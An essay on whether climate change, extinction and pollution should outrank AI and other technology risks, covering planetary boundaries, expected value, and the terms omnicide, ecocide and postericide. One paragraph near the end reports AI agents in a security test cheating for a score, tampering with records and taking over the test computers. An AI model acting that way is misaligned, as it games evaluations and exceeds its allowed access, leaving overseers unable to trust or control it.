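# Whether climate change, pollution and other planetary harms should shape priorities about advanced technology risk

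## What the question is and what a reader needs to know first

Human activity has warmed the climate, driven species to extinction and spread long-lived poisons through air, water and soil. Such damage on a global scale is planetary harm, and some writers go further and call it omnicide, the killing of all or nearly all life. Researchers in a separate field study advanced technology risk, the chance that powerful technologies, such as artificial intelligence (AI) or engineered pathogens, cause a catastrophe. The question is whether the damage people have already done to the planet changes which long-run futures deserve the most effort to prevent.

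A donor could give a million dollars to a group that works on cutting emissions from steel and cement, or to one that funds research into keeping AI systems from pursuing goals their makers never wanted. A friend objects to the second option, arguing that humanity is already destroying the planet, so worrying about a machine that might do so later is a luxury.

The donor finds the remark forceful but cannot tell what follows from it. Perhaps climate change should be funded first because it is happening now. Or perhaps a species with this history should not be trusted with stronger tools, which is a reason to fund the AI research. Someone gloomier might take it as a reason to doubt that human survival is worth much effort.

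### The present state of the planet

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, estimates in its *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) that the average surface temperature from January to September 2026 was about 1.47 °C above the 1850–1900 average. It expects 2015 to 2026 to be the twelve warmest years on record. Temperatures in single years rise and fall with El Niño, a recurring warm phase of the tropical Pacific in which the ocean releases heat. According to WMO's *Earth's climate swings increasingly out of balance*, 2024, which began with a strong El Niño, was about 1.55 °C above the 1850–1900 average, and 2025 was about 1.43 °C above it.

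Carbon dioxide in the air averaged 426.8 parts per million in 2025, or 153% of its 1750 level. According to WMO's *Greenhouse gas levels once again reach record high* (2026), the gas affects the climate for decades and even centuries, so emissions continue to affect the weather long after the people who caused them have died.

The usual reference for species is the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which sorts species by their risk of extinction. The update of 3 December 2026 covers 180,090 species of animals, plants and fungi and lists 50,633 of them as threatened, up from about 40,000 five years earlier, according to 5-tv.ru's *Земля вымирает*, a Russian news report. The count alone is a poor measure of how fast extinction risk is rising, because it also grows as assessors reach more species. The July 2026 edition listed 49,505 threatened species out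 of 175,909, according to El Comercio's *La actualización de la Lista Roja eleva a más de 49.500*, which is 28%, the same share as in December.

Extinction risk varies widely between groups of animals. TSN's *Земля наближається до масового вимирання*, a Ukrainian report on the December update, says 41% of amphibians, 26% of mammals and 11% of birds are at risk. The Straits Times' *Sei whales rebound, swine fever ravages Indonesian pigs* reports that the first global review of freshwater molluscs found 44% at risk, mainly from pollution and from farms drawing off water, and 2.2% already extinct.

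Far fewer species have gone extinct. The July edition lists 951 species as extinct, about half of one per cent of those assessed. That total includes 83 that are extinct only in the wild. The real loss could be much larger, since the list covers only species that somebody has studied, and the assessors had too little information to judge another 20,037. Even so, being threatened is very different from being extinct, and the friend's phrase about destroying the planet doesn't distinguish between the two.

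Shrinking wildlife populations are a third, separate matter. Populations of thousands of vertebrate species fell by 73% on average between 1970 and 2022, according to a report by conservation organisations covered in *Wildlife Populations Have Plunged Globally, But Some Buck the Trend* (Price, 2026). This does not mean that 73% of wild animals have disappeared, because the figure is an average of percentage changes, in which a small population can count as much as a huge one.

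### What a planetary boundary is

A planetary boundary is a limit scientists set for human pressure on one of nine processes that keep the Earth system stable. Their benchmark is the Holocene, the period of roughly 11,700 years in which people developed farming and cities. Researchers track each boundary with one or two control variables, as Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* explains. For climate change, these are the concentration of carbon dioxide and the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap. A zone of increasing risk begins at the boundary, and a high-risk zone lies beyond it.

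Human activity has crossed seven of the nine boundaries, according to the Planetary Health Check (2026), a yearly assessment from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany. The 2025 edition had the same total. Four of the seven now lie in the high-risk zone:

- climate change;
- biosphere integrity, which researchers measure by extinction rates and by the share of plant growth that people take for themselves;
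- biogeochemical flows, meaning the movement of nutrients such as nitrogen and phosphorus, largely from fertiliser;
- novel entities, meaning synthetic chemicals and other new or newly released materials.

Land use, fresh water and ocean acidity are in the zone of increasing risk. We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* reports that all seven broken boundaries are at their highest recorded levels. The other two, the ozone layer and airborne particles, remain within bounds and have improved over the past decade, though particles still exceed safe levels in some regions, including South Asia.

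Crossing a planetary boundary raises the risk of large and possibly irreversible change, according to NDTV's *Earth Has Breached 7 Of 9 Planetary Boundaries, Scientists Warn*. It does not necessarily bring immediate catastrophe. The framework does not imply that a planet past seven of nine boundaries is seven-ninths destroyed, or that crossing the ninth would end civilisation. The boundaries mark conditions that suit human societies, so a planet well outside them could still be full of life, though much of that life would be different.

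The boundary for novel entities is the one closest to the subject of technology. It covers synthetic chemicals, plastics, heavy metals, radioactive materials and genetically modified organisms, including the waste they become. The Stockholm Environment Institute estimates that 350,000 types of manufactured chemicals are on the world market. Global chemical production grew at least fiftyfold between 1950 and 2015, according to *Introduction of novel entities into the biosphere*, from SDES, the French environment ministry's statistical service.

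No one can add up the harm from so many substances, so researchers instead measure the proportion that undergo rigorous safety assessment before widespread use. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Novel entities* explains that scientists consider the boundary crossed because this proportion is low. The measure is better evidence of how societies treat new inventions than of how much damage those inventions have done. It shows that people put new substances into use much faster than they check them, but an untested chemical may turn out to be harmless.

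### Existential catastrophe, longtermism and expected value

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. A collapse of civilisation with no recovery would qualify, as would a worldwide tyranny that never ends. Because the loss must be permanent, a disaster that killed a billion people could fall outside the definition if the survivors rebuilt. Much planetary harm causes terrible suffering but is not existential in this sense.

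Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority, usually because so many people may live in it. If humanity lasts another million years at its present size, with lives of about eighty years, future people will outnumber those alive today by more than ten thousand to one. On that scale, the centuries for which carbon dioxide affects the climate are short, whereas the extinction of a species is permanent. But people can care about advanced technology risk without being longtermists, and many who work on it think it is enough of a reason that a catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people who are alive now.

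Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A programme certain to save 100 lives has an expected value of 100 lives. A programme with a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives, and no effect otherwise, has an expected value of 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 lives. Someone who goes by expected value alone prefers the second, though it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

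Many people find that hard to accept, especially when the probability is itself a guess. We can measure warming with thermometers, but we have no series of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a frequency. The friend's remark is persuasive partly because one harm is visibly under way and the other may never happen. But in an expected value calculation, a certain harm just has a probability of one, and a large enough possible harm can outweigh it.

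### How to compare two problems

Donors who try to do the most good with a fixed sum often compare problems on three measures. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Neglectedness is how little money and work the problem already receives. Tractability is how much of the problem extra resources would solve. Multiplying the three, in suitable units, gives the good that one more gift would do.

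Suppose, using invented numbers, that solving problem A would do 1,000 units of good and solving problem B would do 500. The world spends $100 billion a year on A and $100 million on B, and for either problem a 1% rise in spending solves 0.1% of it. A gift of $1 million then does 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.00001 = 0.001 units of good if spent on A, and 500 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.5 units if spent on B. The gift does 500 times as much good on B, even though B is half as large a problem.

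In the example, if A is climate change, a worse forecast raises its scale, but A would have to be worth 500,000 units instead of 1,000 to match B through scale alone. Past damage that nobody can undo doesn't count in this comparison, because the donor is paying for future prevention or repair. The extinction of a mussel species is a loss, and we may learn something from it about the people who caused it, but no donation can reverse it. Bad news can even lower the value of the next dollar donated if it leads governments to spend much more on the problem.

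The test has weaknesses. The tractability figure is usually the least certain of the three, and for a danger that has never occurred it may be little better than a guess. Multiplying the figures also treats the problems as separate, although a hotter and poorer world might handle dangerous technology worse than a stable one. The answer also depends on what counts as good. Someone who gives weight to wild animals will rate the scale of habitat loss higher than someone who counts only people.

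### Four things the record may be evidence about

The friend's remark could support any of four conclusions, and each needs a premise that the environmental figures do not supply.

The most natural reading of the question is about which danger should get resources first. The claim is then that planetary harm is so large, or so urgent, that work on it should come before work on AI. Temperatures and species counts help to show the scale of the harm, but the claim also requires that a further dollar do more good when spent on planetary harm than on AI risk. Climate measurements can't establish that without some estimate of the danger from AI.

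The argument from the record treats how people handled past planetary harms as evidence of how they will handle new technology. The size of the damage matters less here than how it came about, such as whether anyone had warning and whether anyone acted on it. The large number of untested chemicals supports a gloomy forecast, while the recovery of the ozone layer supports a more hopeful one. Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026) points out that the ozone layer is healing because countries agreed to ban the chemicals that were destroying it. Anyone who makes this argument must also assume that AI or engineered pathogens resemble these older cases in the ways that matter.

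A darker argument from the record is that if people do great harm to other living things and will go on doing it, their survival is worth less than most people suppose, and perhaps less than nothing. Preventing extinction would then be worth little, whether the threat comes from a machine or from the climate. The argument about behaviour leads a donor to the opposite conclusion, because if people are careless with powerful tools, catastrophe is more likely and preventing it is more urgent.

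The remaining issue is how much the loss of other life counts. Surveys can establish that 41% of amphibian species face extinction, but they can't settle whether a frog species matters for its own sake, only because frogs can suffer, or only because people want frogs. The answer affects how great the planetary harm is, and the case against human survival depends heavily on it. It also affects which technological disasters are worst, since a pathogen that killed only humans would spare most of what an attack on the whole biosphere would destroy.

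People can and do accept one of these conclusions without the others. Imagine a toxicologist who has spent thirty years watching chemicals reach the market before anyone tested them. She expects AI companies to behave the same way, so she accepts the argument about behaviour. But she thinks climate work already has far more money than AI safety, she counts only human interests, and she is sure her grandchildren's lives will be worth living. The friend's remark persuades her to fund the AI research. A retired diplomat who helped negotiate the ozone treaty might take the opposite view. He trusts governments to control a new technology once the danger is plain, and he gives to climate work because he thinks the harm there is large and his money would do more to reduce it.

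Someone who values species for their own sake might still want humanity to last. The Arabian oryx died out in the wild in the 1970s, but people bred it in captivity and released it, and about 1,200 adults now live in the wild. Whalers had reduced sei whales to around 15,000 adults by the mid-1970s. There may be about 45,000 today, though that is still 50% to 70% below the 1956 level. Without people there would have been no hunting, but there would also be nobody to repair the damage or move a species out of the way of the next ice age.

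Even the bleak view of human survival does not depend on the argument about behaviour. Someone might expect people to manage AI very competently and see that as the problem, because a secure and prosperous humanity could keep turning wild land into farms and cities for thousands of years.

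## What omnicide, ecocide and extinction each mean

A species is extinct when its last member has died, whatever the cause. An asteroid could end humanity, and so could a series of choices that wronged nobody. In *Endangering Humanity*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon (2017) imagines a world in which most people freely decide not to have children. Humanity would be close to extinction within about a hundred years without anyone having been killed.

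The "-cide" in omnicide and ecocide means killing, so anyone who uses these words is making an accusation as well as describing a loss. Neither word corresponds closely to extinction, since a fire can kill hundreds of millions of animals without ending any species, and a species can disappear because its last few dozen members fail to breed.

### Omnicide as a word for nuclear war

For nine years after Hiroshima, almost nobody thought that nuclear weapons could cause human extinction. Émile Torres (2023), in *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands*, dates the change to 1 March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo released about 15 megatons of energy instead of the expected six. Traces of its fallout reached Japan, Australia, India, the United States and parts of Europe. Bertrand Russell, who had feared only the collapse of civilisation, began to write about "universal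 death". In 1959, the theatre critic Kenneth Tynan proposed a name for the new crime in *The New Yorker*, "omnicide", which he defined as "the murder of everyone".

The word "omnicide" is usually credited to the American philosopher John Somerville. A 1986 Los Angeles Times profile, *Octogenarian Coined ‘Omnicide’ During Lifelong Push for Peace*, and his obituary in the same newspaper, *John Somerville; Peace Activist, Philosopher*, both name him as its inventor. According to the profile, he had started looking for such a word only a few years earlier. But Merriam-Webster's *omnicide* entry dates the first known use to 1959, the year of Tynan's article. Somerville popularized the word and may have arrived at it independently.

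Somerville wanted the word "omnicide" because he thought "war" gave people the wrong idea. He told the Los Angeles Times that most of the human race could survive anything previously called a war. One side could win a war, and a war could even be just, as the fight against Hitler was. He thought none of this could be true of a nuclear exchange that left nobody alive. He defined omnicide as "the annihilation of all human beings by some human beings", according to Torres, and saw it as the last in a series after suicide, infanticide, homicide and genocide.

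This definition is fairly precise, but people soon used the word more loosely. The profile itself also describes omnicide as the killing of all life. Merriam-Webster defines it as the killing of either all life or all human life. Dictionary.com's entry for *omnicide* covers only all life, and gives climate change and nuclear weapons as examples. Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman, who write about AI risk, use the word for the death of nearly all humans. A plague that killed every human and no other animal would therefore be omnicide under some of these definitions but not others. Whether losing all life would be worse than losing humanity is a separate question.

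### Omnicide in the Australian bushfires

In the first days of 2020, the sociologist Danielle Celermajer's *Omnicide* applied the word to the fires burning across Australia rather than to nuclear war. She begins with Raphael Lemkin, the Polish Jewish lawyer who lost his family in the Holocaust and invented the word "genocide" because there was no name for the murder of a people. She thinks the fires exposed a similar gap. She takes "ecocide" to mean the killing of ecosystems, but people, animals, insects, fungi, forests and rivers were all dying together, which she calls "the killing of everything".

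Somerville's omnicide has an obvious culprit in whoever launches the missiles. Celermajer accepts that nobody plotted the deaths of the 500 million wild animals thought to have died in the first month of that summer's fires, but she holds several layers of society responsible. Politicians refused to meet fire chiefs who wanted to warn them, and kept approving coal mines. Media owners sponsored the denial of climate science. Banks and investors kept polluting industries in business. She also includes ordinary people, such as consumers attached to lifestyles that depend on extraction and citizens who don't take the trouble to form well-informed opinions.

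Celermajer explains how such different people could share in one killing by recalling Bob Dylan's song about the death of the boxer Davey Moore. The coach, the crowd, the manager, the gambler, the boxing writer and the other fighter each deny having killed him. Each was only doing what people in that position normally do. She thinks the same is true of people who run for office, maximise profits or live comfortably in a warming world.

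### The legal definition of ecocide

The word ecocide is about as old as omnicide, but lawyers have done much more to develop it. The Oxford English Dictionary traces it to a 1969 Ohio newspaper article about pollution, according to The Spectator Australia's *Aussie Life* (2023). Many accounts, including one in The Indian Express, instead credit the Yale plant biologist Arthur Galston, who used it in 1970. His early research had contributed to Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces sprayed over Vietnam. In 1990, Vietnam became the first country to make ecocide a crime.

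The definition that most campaigners now use comes from a panel of twelve lawyers, who published it in the Stop Ecocide Foundation's *Commentary and Core Text* (2021). They wrote it as an amendment to the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries individuals for the gravest international crimes. A prosecutor would have to prove five things:

- An unlawful or wanton act. The act either breaks national or international law, or shows reckless disregard for damage that would be clearly excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits. Failing to act can count, and so can a series of acts that add up.
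- Knowledge. The accused was aware of the danger.
- Substantial likelihood. The damage was a serious prospect, though the panel gives no percentage.
- Severity. The damage would involve very serious harm to some element of the environment, which covers land, living things, ice, water, air and outer space. Grave effects on human life or on natural, cultural or economic resources count too.
- Extent or duration. The damage would spread beyond a limited area, cross a border, or affect a whole ecosystem, a whole species or a large number of people. Alternatively, it would be irreversible, or nature could not repair it within a reasonable time.

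Suppose the director of a mine reads an engineer's report that a dam full of toxic sludge has a one-in-three chance of bursting within the year, which would poison a river in two countries for decades. Repairs would cost a small part of the year's profit, but the director decides against them. Even if no safety law forbids this decision, it is wanton because the damage would be far out of proportion to the money saved. The director knows of the danger, the chance is substantial, and the damage would be severe, widespread and long-term. The director has therefore committed ecocide even if the dam holds, but would not have done so without knowing of the danger.

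The example reflects two choices by the panel. First, it set a lower bar for the mental element, the state of mind required for guilt. Most lawyers read the Rome Statute's default rule as requiring the accused to have been almost certain of the result. The panel requires only awareness that the damage is substantially likely, because few people who wreck an ecosystem are certain that they will. Second, the panel made ecocide a crime of endangerment, which means a person is guilty of creating the danger whether or not the damage follows.

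The panel requires the damage to be severe and either widespread or long-lasting. This is a compromise between two existing standards. A 1976 treaty against manipulating the environment as a weapon applies if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe, while the ICC's existing war crime of environmental damage requires all three. The panel also dropped the older area thresholds of hundreds or thousands of square kilometres, because they could exclude the poisoning of thousands of people in one city and make little sense for a change in the climate.

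### Where the ecocide amendment stands

Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding ecocide to the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court in September 2024, and the proposal was still pending in November 2026, according to Global Voices (2026). It needs votes from two-thirds of the member states, or 82 of the 123 that Global Voices counts. If adopted, it would bind only the states that accept it. China, India and the United States, the three largest emitters of greenhouse gases, don't belong to the court.

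*Skeptical Thoughts on the Proposed Crime of “Ecocide” (That Isn’t)* (2021), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that an amendment adding ecocide to the crimes covered by the International Criminal Court (ICC) would be largely symbolic, because the states most likely to commit ecocide would decline it. That is probably right about the ICC in the near future. The court's survival is also at risk. The United States imposed sanctions on the whole court on 9 October 2026, as Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) describes. Some member states, whose annual meeting runs from 30 November to 7 December 2026, have reportedly considered exempting heads of state from prosecution to satisfy Washington. This would protect some of the people whom supporters of an ecocide law hope to prosecute.

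National law has moved faster. Twelve countries have made ecocide or an equivalent offence a crime, according to Stop Ecocide International, a campaign group cited by Global Voices. Mauritius was the most recent, in April 2026. In 2025 the Council of Europe adopted a convention that, according to The Indian Express, is the first binding treaty to criminalise severe and large-scale environmental destruction. The ICC's prosecutors published a policy in December 2025 on pursuing environmental damage under the court's four existing crimes.

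### How the words differ

No court recognises omnicide as a crime, but the paper *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a convention against the intentional destruction of humanity. Its author, who shared it on a forum for people interested in doing the most good, worries that new technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses could allow many governments, and even small groups, to end humanity on their own. One reader replied that the law should also include something like manslaughter, for people who run a high risk of destroying humanity without meaning to.

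McKinnon's proposed crime of postericide would cover them. She defines it as intentional or reckless conduct of a kind that could bring humanity near to extinction. Humanity is near extinction, in her sense, when a process is under way that would end the species if it continued. Eight billion people would therefore be near extinction on the day before a fatal physics experiment, while a few thousand people living securely would not be. She compares the offence to drunk driving, which is a crime even when the driver gets home safely.

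| Term | Who dies | Is intent needed? | Must the deed be complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Every human | No, and there may be no culprit | Yes |
| Omnicide, as Somerville defined it | Every human, killed by other humans | The definition mentions none | Yes |
| Omnicide, as Celermajer uses it | Humans, animals, plants and ecosystems together | No | No, since she uses it while most life survives |
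| Ecocide, as the Stop Ecocide Foundation's panel defined it | Possibly nobody | No, knowledge of a substantial likelihood is enough | No |
| Postericide, as McKinnon defines it | Possibly nobody | Intent or recklessness | No |

Genocide requires an intention to destroy a group, but the killers need not succeed. Somerville's omnicide requires everyone to die, whether or not anyone intends it. That definition is a poor basis for a law, because nobody would be left to hold a trial. Any workable law would have to punish attempting omnicide or creating a danger of it.

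McKinnon believes that international criminal law has no precedent for crimes of endangerment. The Stop Ecocide Foundation's panel disagrees, citing the war crime of launching an attack knowing that it will cause excessive environmental damage. The attacker is guilty even if the damage never happens. This precedent is real but narrower than the panel needs, because the attacker must know that the damage will follow. Ecocide and postericide would also cover people who knew only that damage might follow.

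### Four test cases

In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere and blocks sunlight, causing famines that last for years. In *Out on a Nuclear Limb*, the philosopher Douglas Lackey (1987) accepted that this could kill two billion of the roughly five billion people then alive, but added that "this is still not omnicide". He was correct by Somerville's definition, and Torres reports that, according to the most recent studies, even an all-out nuclear war would leave survivors. Such a war would very probably count as ecocide, though, because leaders who launched hundreds of weapons could hardly claim not to know the danger, and no social or economic benefit could match the damage.

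The bushfires are not omnicide by Somerville's definition either. Whether they involve ecocide depends on identifying an act by a person, because a dry forest catching fire is not in itself a crime. A minister's approval of a coal mine is an act, but one mine adds only a little to global warming, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the approval carried a substantial likelihood of severe damage. The panel's rule about acts that add up might help, since it plainly covers one minister who approves twenty mines, but the panel does not explain whether that minister is also responsible for mines that others approved. Ignoring the fire chiefs could count as a failure to act if the minister knew what was likely to follow.

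Decades of carbon emissions have done the kind of damage the panel describes, but they don't fit its description of the crime well. The damage is severe, crosses national borders and is partly irreversible. However, most emissions have been legal and came from heating homes, growing food and moving goods, so it is hard to show that the damage was clearly excessive compared with the benefits. For much of the period, the people responsible also didn't know about the danger. McKinnon thinks that ordinary people's emissions since about 1750 were not wrongful. She reserves the charge for those with unusual influence, and imagines a president who dismisses climate science and pulls out of the Paris Agreement, leading China to withdraw too.

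The fourth case is an AI that kills every human but leaves the forests standing. This is human extinction, but it falls outside Celermajer's omnicide because almost everything else survives. Whether it fits Somerville's definition, which requires killing "by some human beings", depends on who did the killing. If we treat the AI as a weapon, its makers or users killed everyone. If it was pursuing goals that nobody gave it, the quoted phrase is no longer accurate, although people built the AI. Ecocide is also an awkward fit, because the panel counts grave effects on human life as severe damage only when they are part of damage to the environment, which is unharmed in this case.

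Postericide fits better, provided that the makers were reckless, but the evidence needed to show this is weak. McKinnon borrows a test from the philosopher Henry Shue for when we can ignore the exact probability of a disaster. The possible loss must be massive, we must understand how it would come about and see the conditions for it building up, and prevention must not cost too much. Climate change easily meets the second condition, because the physics is well known and we can measure the carbon dioxide. In 2017, McKinnon put AI among the dangers for which there is much less evidence and theory. Much of the disagreement about AI is still over how well anyone understands the way a powerful AI could lead to human extinction.

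### The argument for one word

Still, in all four cases, some people pursue something they want and, without asking, put at risk what everybody else depends on. The people in danger include those not yet born, who can't object. We have the word "murder" for killing a person and "genocide" for trying to destroy a people, but no established word for endangering everyone at once. Lemkin's success suggests that a name can help people recognise such a wrong and build a law around it. On this view, using separate words for the missile, the mine and the machine would be a mistake, because we would miss that they are examples of the same wrong.

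Several legal writers make parts of this argument. Kate Mackintosh, who helped to lead the 2021 panel, calls severe environmental damage "a crime against everyone" in *The ICC Should Recognize Ecocide as an International Crime* (2021). *Ecocide, the Anthropocene, and the International Criminal Court* quotes the legal scholar Frédéric Mégret, who regards environmental crimes as a threat to "the existence of global communal life".

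The philosopher Larry May holds that a crime against humanity must target people because they belong to some group smaller than humanity, such as a religion or an ethnic group. McKinnon points out that the law would then not cover endangering the whole species, because doing so singles nobody out. It would be strange if trying to kill a tenth of humanity were an international crime but trying to kill all of it were not. She concludes, convincingly, that May's condition is a mistake.

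The case for including forests and animals under the same word is weaker. Rebecca Hamilton (2025), in *Criminalizing Ecocide*, wants the law to recognise that humans are inseparable from nature. But most other species would survive without us, as the AI case illustrates, though we could not live without them. The death of humanity is therefore worth distinguishing from the death of everything. The four cases have reckless endangerment in common, which is a much more ordinary idea than the killing of everything.

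### What the word hides

Lackey's complaint about nuclear winter applies even more strongly to the bushfires. If two billion human deaths are not omnicide, then neither are 500 million animal deaths on one continent. Someone who hears the word but still sees plenty of birds in the garden may conclude that the warnings about climate change are false too. And if we call a terrible fire season omnicide, we no longer have a distinct word for an event that would kill everyone.

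Researchers use the plainer term "global catastrophe" for some partial losses. A review, *Extinction of the Human Species* (2025), mentions two thresholds for it. One is 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and the other is the death of a tenth of the world's population, which today would mean more than 800 million people. The thresholds are far apart and somewhat arbitrary, but anyone can check whether a disaster has reached them.

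Celermajer could reply that she is describing a process that has begun, as a doctor might call a disease fatal while the patient is still alive. She does write that people are creating conditions in which omnicide is "inevitable". However, that turns the word into a forecast, which needs evidence. The deaths of 500 million animals are evidence that climate change can do enormous damage, but they don't establish how likely it is to kill everything, and she offers no other estimate.

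The word "omnicide" also blurs differences in intent. A general who orders a nuclear strike, a minister who approves a mine against scientific advice and a nurse who drives to work have all contributed to one of the four cases. Calling all three guilty of omnicide puts far too much blame on the nurse or far too little on the general. Guilty people have good reason to favour an account in which everyone is guilty. An oil executive, for example, could quote the song about Davey Moore in self-defence.

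Having a word for a disaster does not make the disaster more likely, so neither side can strengthen its case by using or avoiding "omnicide". People adopted the word because they believed a nuclear war would kill every human being, and it is just as frightening now that studies suggest otherwise. Torres suspects that fears of human extinction from AI are exaggerated in the same way, but admits that a thousand failed prophecies don't prove the next one false. This argument from past predictions is also weakened by a difference between the two threats, since a hostile AI might search for survivors, unlike radioactive fallout.

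### Whether a new crime needs a new idea of guilt

Celermajer anticipated the objection about intent and replies that "a new crime also requires a new understanding of culpability". Even for genocide, she argues, requiring proof of specific intent has been one of the law's most serious defects, because killers rarely reveal their intentions. The requirement would be unworkable for omnicide, since nobody intends to kill everything and everyone would therefore be acquitted.

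She is right that guilt does not require a wish to destroy. The 2021 definition of ecocide, which lawyers wrote the year after her essay, shows how the law could make the change she asks for. It does not require intent, and it covers failures to act and acts that accumulate. People are guilty under it if they knew of a serious danger and carried on. The politicians in her essay might well fall under it, as might an investor who had read the warnings.

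But the same definition covers only part of her list. It requires the accused to have known of the danger, while Celermajer also blames citizens who never bothered to find out. It also requires the damage to be clearly excessive compared with the benefits, and a single commuter's share of the damage is tiny. She describes responsibility as "various and layered" but gives no way to tell how much belongs to each layer. A consumer may well have a duty to vote differently or buy less, but failing in that duty is far less serious than committing what she calls "the gravest of all crimes".

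A good name for a crime can still be useful. It can establish who counts as a victim, so that a court can hear a case about a poisoned river without first finding a person the poison injured. It can also make company directors aware that carelessness on a large enough scale may lead to prison. But McKinnon sees practical dangers even in naming a crime. Powerful people might hide their actions to avoid prosecution, which would make a catastrophe more likely, and an ambitious new crime might further weaken already fragile international law. Her second worry looks stronger now than it did in 2017, because the ICC is under American sanctions.

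The name does little to help someone decide where to give money. It may draw a donor's attention to a harm they had overlooked, or lead them to ask whether animals and forests should count. To convict the mine director, a prosecutor has to prove what he or she knew about a particular dam. A donor choosing between climate work and AI safety has to estimate how probable each catastrophe is, how much would be lost and how much difference the money would make, and those estimates don't depend on the word Tynan suggested.

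## Whether climate change and pollution should come before technology risk

The friend's argument that worrying about AI is a luxury has three premises: planetary harm is certain and already under way, a catastrophe from advanced technology is only a forecast, and people should deal with known harms before forecast ones. If all three are true, climate change and pollution should come before AI.

Many people think climate change should come before technology risk. In 2023, leading technologists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Pollsters found that 59% of the public agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Those who disagreed most commonly said that other problems mattered more, and they often named climate change.

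### Known harms and forecast harms

Planetary harm is already under way, but a donation made today can only reduce future warming and pollution. The size of that future harm has to be forecast, as does the harm from AI. The forecasts for warming and pollution are much better than any about AI, but climate scientists understand the most extreme outcomes least, and those outcomes matter most to whether humanity survives.

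No AI has caused a global catastrophe, but some of the evidence about AI risk comes from systems that already exist. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that AI agents taking a computer security test cheated to get a good score and tampered with records. The agents, which OpenAI was testing, ended up taking over the computers that ran the test, according to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group. Nobody died, and the incident was far less serious than a takeover of the world, but it was an observed event.

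The weakest premise in the argument for putting climate change and pollution first is that known harms should take priority over forecast ones. Governments that followed this rule in the 1980s would have ignored climate change, because most of its damage was still a forecast, while smog and sewage were already visible. Anyone who thinks governments should have acted sooner on carbon dioxide already accepts that a forecast can justify action.

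In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) defends a different rule: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned before the launch that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle, while its engineers put the real chance at about 1 in 100.

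One objection to Price's rule is that it could forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a terrible outcome with a tiny probability. Price replies that experts give an AI disaster a probability that is far from tiny. His rule applies equally to extreme climate change, so it doesn't put AI first, and he wants people to work on present and future risks together.

Whether climate change should come before AI depends on how likely AI is to kill everyone, even for someone who rejects longtermism. Suppose, using an invented figure, that climate change is certain to kill 80 million people this century. If AI has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people, its expected death toll is also 80 million. At 10% it is 800 million, and at one in a million it is 8,000.

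The friend's point is stronger when it is about remedies. Replacing a coal plant prevents a roughly known amount of emissions, whereas nobody can be sure which AI research, if any, will prevent a catastrophe. This is a good reason to lower our estimate of the value of a gift to AI safety, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. But it concerns how hard the problem is to solve, and it would disappear if someone found a reliable way to keep AI under control.

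### How likely climate change is to end humanity

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in his 2020 book *The Precipice* that climate change has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century, according to the philosopher David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*. Ord meant his figures only to give the right order of magnitude. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 review, *Extinction of the Human Species*, notes that critics consider his climate estimate too high. It also reports that the philosopher William MacAskill, drawing on research by John Halstead, agrees with Ord that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low.

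The case for a low figure starts with emissions, which are lower than many scientists once feared because of clean energy and government policy. Under the policies in force in 2022, the world was expected to warm by about 2.7 °C, with around a 5% chance of 4 °C and well under a 1% chance of 6 °C. Burning every recoverable fossil fuel would most likely warm the planet by about 7 °C, with a one-in-six chance of more than 9.5 °C, but it seems unlikely that anyone would keep mining the last of the coal as cleaner energy gets cheaper.

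The most plausible way for heat to kill everyone is a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming feeds on itself until the planet is uninhabitable. In climate models, this requires at least 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The air now contains about 427, and there is probably not enough recoverable fossil fuel to reach 3,000. The Earth has also been as much as 17 °C hotter, and some life survived. Together, these points imply a direct extinction risk of no more than about 1 in 100,000 over all time. This is far below Ord's figure, though his also includes catastrophes that people survive.

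An estimate as low as 1 in 100,000 deserves some suspicion, because the chance that the models have left out something important is surely greater than that. Hot periods in the distant past show that animals can live on a much warmer Earth, but those animals didn't depend on crops such as wheat, as people do.

Luke Kemp and colleagues make this kind of objection in their 2022 paper "Climate Endgame". They argue that the worst outcomes, including global catastrophe and human extinction, remain "dangerously unexplored", a phrase quoted in the review *Extinction of the Human Species*. The review gives an example of what standard forecasts could be missing. In one model, when carbon dioxide reaches about 1,300 parts per million, three times today's concentration, the low clouds that shade much of the ocean break up, adding a further 8 °C of warming. The modellers say this result is very uncertain.

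Kemp and colleagues are right that scientists should study these cases. Price's rule supports this, since the research is cheap and the possible loss is enormous. But not knowing how bad something could be is a reason to widen the range of estimates, and doesn't show that the true figure is near the top. Someone persuaded by "Climate Endgame" might reasonably raise their estimate from 1 in 100,000 to Ord's 1 in 1,000, or somewhat higher, but they would need more evidence to reach 1 in 10.

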